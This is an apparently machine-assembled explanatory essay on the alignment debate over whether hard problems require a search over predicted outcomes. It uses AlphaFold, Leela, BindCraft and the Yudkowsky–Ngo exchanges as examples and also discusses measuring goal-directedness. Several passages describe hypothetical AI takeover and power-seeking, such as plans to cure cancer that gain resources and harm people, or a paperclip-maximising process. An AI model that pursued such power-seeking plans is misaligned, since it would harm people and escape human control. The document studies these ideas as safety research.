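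Another approach defines search by its inputs and outputs rather than its steps. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves or solves it. This definition excludes AlphaFold, which accepts only one kind of problem. But a commenter, Oliver Sourbut, objected that it seems to include formulas such as the standard one for fitting a line to data, which gives the best answer in one calculation without considering any others. Sourbut reserves "search" for processes that weigh proposals.

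### Five conditions

The alignment dispute is about something narrower than search, namely choosing among options by comparing their predicted results. A process does this if it meets five conditions:

1. It represents several options.
2. The options are things that the system itself can do or output.
3. It links each option to a predicted result.
4. It scores the results.
5. The scores decide which option it takes.

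A condition belongs on this list only if dropping it would let in something that is plainly not a search over outcomes.

The most doubtful requirement is that the process consider several options. Suppose a driver thinks of one road, predicts that it will get them home in time, and sets off. Sourbut describes skilled problem-solvers who work this way. They recall a single method, check that it will work and use it, but would have tried another if the check had failed. This seems close enough to count as a search over outcomes. A driver who would take the road regardless of the prediction is not searching. So the process must at least be able to reject an option and turn to another.

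The options don't have to be complete plans either. Wentworth describes someone planning a trip to the grocery store, who starts from a crowded calendar and the need to get frozen food home. Suppose there are 12 stores and 20 free slots in the week, which makes 240 possible trips. If only two of the slots are just before the planner goes home, the frozen food rules out 216 trips at once. The planner then picks one of the two slots and whichever store is nearest. The planner never lists the 240 trips, but still rejects most of them by predicting that the food would melt.

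The options must also be the system's own. Someone watching a chess match on television might compare White's possible moves by where they lead and correctly predict that White will play the best one. This thinking meets the other four conditions, with the scores deciding which move the viewer names. But White chooses the move, and the viewer only predicts it. A predictor can therefore contain a search over somebody else's outcomes, though it would take very little to turn this viewer into a player.

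A search over outcomes has to compare predicted results. Without this condition, any comparison would qualify, including the grid search for the square root of 2. A "result" here means something that follows from taking the option, such as the position after a move. The grid search doesn't predict results in this sense, because the square of 1.4 is 1.96 whether or not anyone chooses 1.4. The condition is hard to state precisely, since it excludes almost nothing if "result" can mean the output of any calculation. Yudkowsky's 2021 description of hard problems, with one function to compute a result and another to grade it, also fits the grid search, which squares each number and measures how far the square is from 2.

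A search over outcomes has to score the results it predicts. A navigation app might list three roads alphabetically with their arrival times and leave the choice to the driver. The app and the driver together search over outcomes, but the app alone does not. The score can be a ranking instead of a number, since a ranking is enough to make a choice.

Finally, the scores have to affect the choice. A person may compare the effects of two diets and then eat as usual. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's network represents a winning line and plays something else. To check this, an experimenter has to change the scores inside the system and see whether the choice changes.

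Meeting all five conditions is not in itself a sign that a system is dangerous. None of them requires the results to be in the physical world or the system to have a lasting aim. A program that searches every line of play in Nim meets all five.

### The conditions applied

The table applies the conditions to six processes, going by their visible operation and leaving aside what may happen inside their networks.

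| Process | Several options | Its own options | Predicted result for each | Results scored | Scores decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search in Go | Yes | Yes, moves | Later positions | Yes | Yes |
| Proof search in AlphaProof | Yes | Yes, tactics | Remaining goals | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold's recycling | No, one draft | Yes, shapes | No | No | No |
| Diffusion denoising | No, one draft | Yes, images | A best guess of the finished image | No | No |
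| Policy network | Yes | Yes, moves | No | No | No |
| Value network ranking moves | Yes | Yes, moves | Chance of winning | Yes | Yes |

Proof search does not always meet all five conditions. GPT-f also grew a tree of proof steps, each of which left definite goals still to prove. But it scored the steps by their probability and never scored the remaining goals, so it was a generate-and-evaluate search, though not a search over outcomes.

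AlphaFold's confidence scores rate the shape itself and don't affect recycling. A standard run uses a score to choose among shapes from five networks, but AlphaFold still doesn't predict what would follow from outputting one shape or another, and the real protein folds the same way whatever AlphaFold outputs.

A diffusion model comes closer, because its network estimates the finished image at every step. Ordinary sampling uses that estimate only to revise the draft, whereas Singhal and colleagues' steering method uses it to choose among several drafts. Steering therefore meets all five conditions with the same network and weights, so whether a diffusion model searches over outcomes depends on the program that runs it.

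A policy network rates each move directly by giving it a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities to match the moves that an earlier search preferred. However, experiments on Leela show that its policy network uses some later moves in hard puzzles. They have not shown that it scores the futures it represents.

The value network is the hardest case to classify. Its output is a single number that is both the prediction and the score, and the network can produce it without representing any particular future. Yet the program compares its moves by how well each is likely to turn out and plays the best one. This meets the five conditions for a search over outcomes, though it relies entirely on predictions learned in advance. If the goal of the game changed, the network would keep predicting results under the old goal, much like a rat with only a stored value for pressing the lever.

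### AlphaFold as a counterexample

The argument from AlphaFold has three premises:

1. Solving a hard problem well requires a search over outcomes.
2. AlphaFold solves a hard problem well.
3. AlphaFold does not search over outcomes.

These claims cannot all be true. Critics accept the claims about AlphaFold and reject the general claim about hard problems. Defenders of the general claim have to show that AlphaFold does search over outcomes, that its problem is not hard in the relevant way, or that the general claim was about something else.

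One reply is that AlphaFold's layers may improve a protein's shape by lowering a learned energy, as Roney and Ovchinnikov propose. The evidence for this is mixed. Even if it is true, the energy only scores the shape, and nothing in the process predicts what will follow from choosing it. AlphaFold would be closer to an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but it would not be a search over outcomes. The reply therefore supports only the weaker claim that solving hard problems requires some kind of optimization.

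Another reply is that the search took place earlier, and natural selection is a better candidate for it than AlphaFold's training. Training used gradient descent, which is iterative refinement and doesn't obviously involve rival options either. Evolution did select among variants, by their actual rather than predicted consequences. Over billions of years, it filtered the related sequences that AlphaFold relies on by removing many of the mutations that stopped a protein from working.

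This reply may well be right, but it changes the claim from "a system that solves hard problems must search over outcomes" to "some process must have selected for good outcomes at some point." The new claim is compatible with a finished system that never compares consequences, which is what the critics say AlphaFold is. To conclude that the finished system is dangerous, one would also have to show that training passes on the dangerous part.

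### Prediction and steering

The most promising reply is that the claim was not about prediction. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards an outcome. Good predictors tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, but good steerers may pursue different outcomes, as when two equally skilled generals fight for opposite sides.

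The supplement explains this with a scoring rule. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a predictor that gives it probability p receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. Its average score is

0.8 · ln(p) + 0.2 · ln(1 − p)

For an event that happens 80% of the time, a predictor's expected log score is highest, at −0.50, when it gives the event a probability of 0.8. The score drops to −0.54 at a probability of 0.9, and a predictor that claims certainty scores minus infinity the first time it is wrong. Training on this score therefore pushes every predictor towards 80%. No similar rule determines which outcome a system that steers should aim for.

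AlphaFold is a predictor in this sense, because it aims at a right answer, the shape the protein actually takes. In 2021, a commenter objected that AlphaFold 2 had not entirely solved protein folding because it needs related sequences, which limits its use for inventing proteins. Yudkowsky replied that the full problem at that level is to start from a chemical function and find a protein that performs it, subject to the constraints of the wet surroundings in which it has to work. AlphaFold 2 does not find proteins for a given function.

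If the claim covers only steering, AlphaFold is no longer a counterexample, and the relevant case is protein design, which does seem to involve search. In BindCraft, the options are sequences, and AlphaFold 2 predicts how each protein would attach to its target, which would be a result of making the protein. BindCraft keeps the designs with the best predicted fit, so it meets all five conditions.

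This supports the narrower claim that design requires a search over outcomes. It does not support the further claim that such a search is dangerous by default, because BindCraft predicts only how molecules fit together. BindCraft cannot represent the people who run it, so it cannot compare plans that involve them. It also does not solve the full problem that Yudkowsky described, since a protein may need to do more inside a living thing than attach to a target.

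Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that building an AI to predict rather than steer would make it safe. They argue that superhuman prediction takes work, so a very good predictor would also have to steer. For example, a physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves may have to design an experiment, find halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even deciding what to think about next is, in their view, a kind of steering.

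AlphaFold shows that this steering doesn't have to happen in the system that makes the predictions. Scientists chose which proteins to study, ran the experiments and published the structures. AlphaFold learned from the results, so it needed no experiments of its own. This works only where people have already collected suitable data. A system that had to predict something nobody had measured might well need to plan its own experiments. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in the 2021 conversation, saying that an AI is structurally less dangerous if it only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran than if it does active science.

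The claim about hard problems becomes circular if every problem that a system solves without searching over outcomes is afterwards judged not to have been hard, because then the claim can never be wrong. People have misjudged how much intelligence a problem requires before. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best chess players might be intelligent enough to give up chess for philosophy. Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that superintelligent machines would be able to solve protein folding, but acknowledged that he had no way to foresee that a system well below human general intelligence would do it by 2021.

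### The work and the engine

These replies reflect a disagreement about what to look at. Ngo wanted to know how a system arrives at its answers. One of his examples was the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see, which recognises objects very well without seeming to search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed that the visual cortex may not search much, but added that no animal is only a visual cortex.

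Ngo then described a planner that receives a situation and a goal and writes a plan. If the situation is imaginary, the planner writes a plan that would work there, and nothing happens in the real world. This seemed to Ngo different from an agent trying to achieve something in its own situation. In terms of the five conditions, the planner compares plans by their predicted results in the given situation, and it does not choose its words for their effect on the reader.

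Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner might be somewhat safer if anyone could build it, but doubted that training would reliably produce one. If somebody gave it the real world as its situation, it would plan for the real world with no internal change. On this view, the danger is already present in the structure of the planning. The same applies to the television viewer who can name the best move.

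Yudkowsky separates the danger from any particular mechanism by imagining a mindless time machine that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to the most paperclips. It represents no options and predicts nothing, so it fails the five conditions. It would still be extremely dangerous to people, because their bodies contain materials that could be used to make paperclips.

A commenter on the conversation tried to clarify the disagreement by defining two terms. An "outcome pump" is anything that reliably brings about an outcome, as judged by observers. A "consequentialist" selects its actions by its own predictions of their consequences. The commenter took Yudkowsky's side to be claiming that only consequentialists can be outcome pumps, and mentioned fires and black holes as apparent exceptions. Yudkowsky asked the commenter to set aside that sense of "consequentialist" and to "understand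 the work before understanding the engines".

The 2025 supplement also makes the comparison with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but all turn other forms of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent. The stock market predicts company earnings, and Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate, although neither works much like a brain.

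Another commenter suspected that physics developed in the opposite order, and that the general idea of work grew out of close study of particular engines. The dates give this some support, since Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824, about 25 years before physicists stated the general laws of thermodynamics. If intelligence is similar, the experiments on Leela and the Sokoban network may be necessary for a good theory of the work it does.

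### What each view makes of stored values

A table of results for Nim illustrates the two views. Someone who judges a system by how it computes its moves will say that the search happened when a program filled in the table. The finished table only stores the results, so using it no longer involves comparing consequences, or whatever is worrying about doing so. Someone who judges a system by what it achieves will say that a player using the table wins every game that a player using a full search would win, and that an opponent can't tell the two players apart.

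Yudkowsky gave a cat as a natural example of this. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments may follow all over its brain. The cat later uses the adjusted patterns without any obvious search, but they all help it catch mice because past failures and successes shaped them. Yudkowsky counts these patterns as pieces of consequentialism spread through the cat. He excludes any part of the brain to the extent that missing a mouse doesn't change it. A value network would also count, since wins and losses set its weights.

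The two views differ on what is important about a trained network. On the engine view, it is whether the network still compares consequences when people use it, because a network that doesn't will keep acting as it did in training when the situation changes. On the work view, it is the range of situations in which the network still gets its result. A table for Nim does well against every opponent but fails as soon as the rules change, so its range is narrow.

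Yudkowsky expects a system to need real search if it must handle a wide enough range of situations. The world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require very complicated behaviour. A rulebook that told a bureaucrat what to do in every situation would need an unmanageable number of rules, whereas someone who understood the goal could work out what to do each time. Even chess has far too many positions for anyone to store the right move for each.

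The weak point in this argument is that a trained network does not store a separate rule for each situation. The 270-million-parameter chess network showed that learned estimates can apply far beyond memorised cases, but KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that they can also fail badly in an unfamiliar position. Both results come from games with fixed rules, and open-world tasks are likely to contain more that is unfamiliar. It is still uncertain how much a system can rely on learned estimates in those tasks before it needs to work out consequences afresh.

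### How hard is hard enough

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon's partly fictionalised conversation with Wentworth, applies the same reasoning to curing cancer. The argument starts from a list of every possible plan, ranked by how likely each is to work. The Wentworth character says that most of the plans that would work involve gaining resources or power, and that most ways of doing so would harm people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident. This is true of the list before any machine chooses or acts, so a program that only writes plans would face the same problem as one that carries them out.

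In a reply, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form for each task, but it fails for chess, since chess programs win without acquiring anything, while Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Its form therefore cannot show whether it holds for curing cancer. AlphaFold raises the same difficulty with a real scientific problem.

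A commenter answered that chess programs search through actions and their consequences but are safe because chess is easy and has little to do with the rest of the world. The commenter argued that founding a company is difficult and closely involves the rest of the world, so a system that could do it would probably be dangerous. Ngo agreed that difficulty and involvement with the world matter, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

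Ngo was asking about the first AI that can do a given task. People evolved to compete with each other and build societies, and are comparatively bad at abstract science. An AI trained differently might have the opposite strengths, and could make important discoveries while it was still bad at gaining power. Ngo expected this reasoning to fail at some point, because a sufficiently general system could take over even if it was better at other things.

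The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since partly answered the question of where the line falls. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025) treats the danger as a matter of degree that depends on what an AI learns. Learning programming, AI research, human psychology and the theory of conflict would make an AI dangerous sooner than learning medicine would. MIRI imagines a weak AI that extracts only the medical facts from research papers, so that a second AI could learn from them without also learning about people or computers.

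MIRI thinks the second AI would still need "reasonably general prediction and steering capabilities". It could not keep improving forever without working out more about the world, because medical facts depend on it. But it might produce cures for cancer before the first warning signs appeared. MIRI recommends against trying this, and thinks most ways of running such a project would kill everyone if it succeeded in building powerful AI. Even so, MIRI concedes that a system might do very valuable science without being dangerous, which brings its view closer to Ngo's. The remaining dispute is over how far a narrow system could get and whether anyone would stop in time.

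AI has advanced quickly in mathematics since Ngo raised it as an example, but this progress has not settled the question. The prover Aristotle's solutions to open Erdős problems fit Ngo's expectation that a system could become very good at proofs without being good at everything else. OpenAI used agents to prove its Navier–Stokes result, a very hard theorem, but a narrower system might have been able to prove it too.

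### Whether anyone can measure a goal

To judge a system by its work, one has to say which outcome it is steering towards. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can do this objectively. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, based only on behaviour, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its actions by assuming it is optimising a particular measure of success. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores zero.

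Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern odd cases. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a wandering mouse looks the same as one that is searching hard. Likewise, if the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every path is equally good for reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure assigns zero goal-directedness towards anything the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with such cases, but say that whether it does depends on how one models the mouse's choices.

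Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer, because the same behaviour fits many goals, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can tell any two of these goals apart with a new test, such as offering the mouse other food, but there will always be other goals that the test can't tell apart.

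Other agents make measurement harder still. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and one sees the other walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best move depends on which is true. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning. Methods exist for calculating the best behaviour, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

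The same problem arises when we look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed networks from their activations. Xu and Rivera assumed that sparse feedback produces goal-directedness, so their examples were networks trained with sparse feedback and, for comparison, networks trained with frequent feedback. The classifiers can be no more reliable than that assumption, and they too would have to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, and they propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents.

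This is a serious problem for the work view, because measuring how strongly a system steers towards an outcome requires a description of that outcome. In practice a rough description is often enough. For example, we can predict that Stockfish will win without deciding exactly what it is aiming for. A rough description is less useful for predicting what a system would do in a situation it has never met, where similar goals lead to different actions.

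This problem affects the five conditions less, because an experimenter can test several of them without naming a goal. The experimenter can check whether a network represents two options, and whether changing its internal numbers changes its choice. But testing whether the network scores results does require naming a goal, because the experimenter has to say what the scores measure. The numbers in the Sokoban network, for example, usually favour the shorter route, but they do not measure length.
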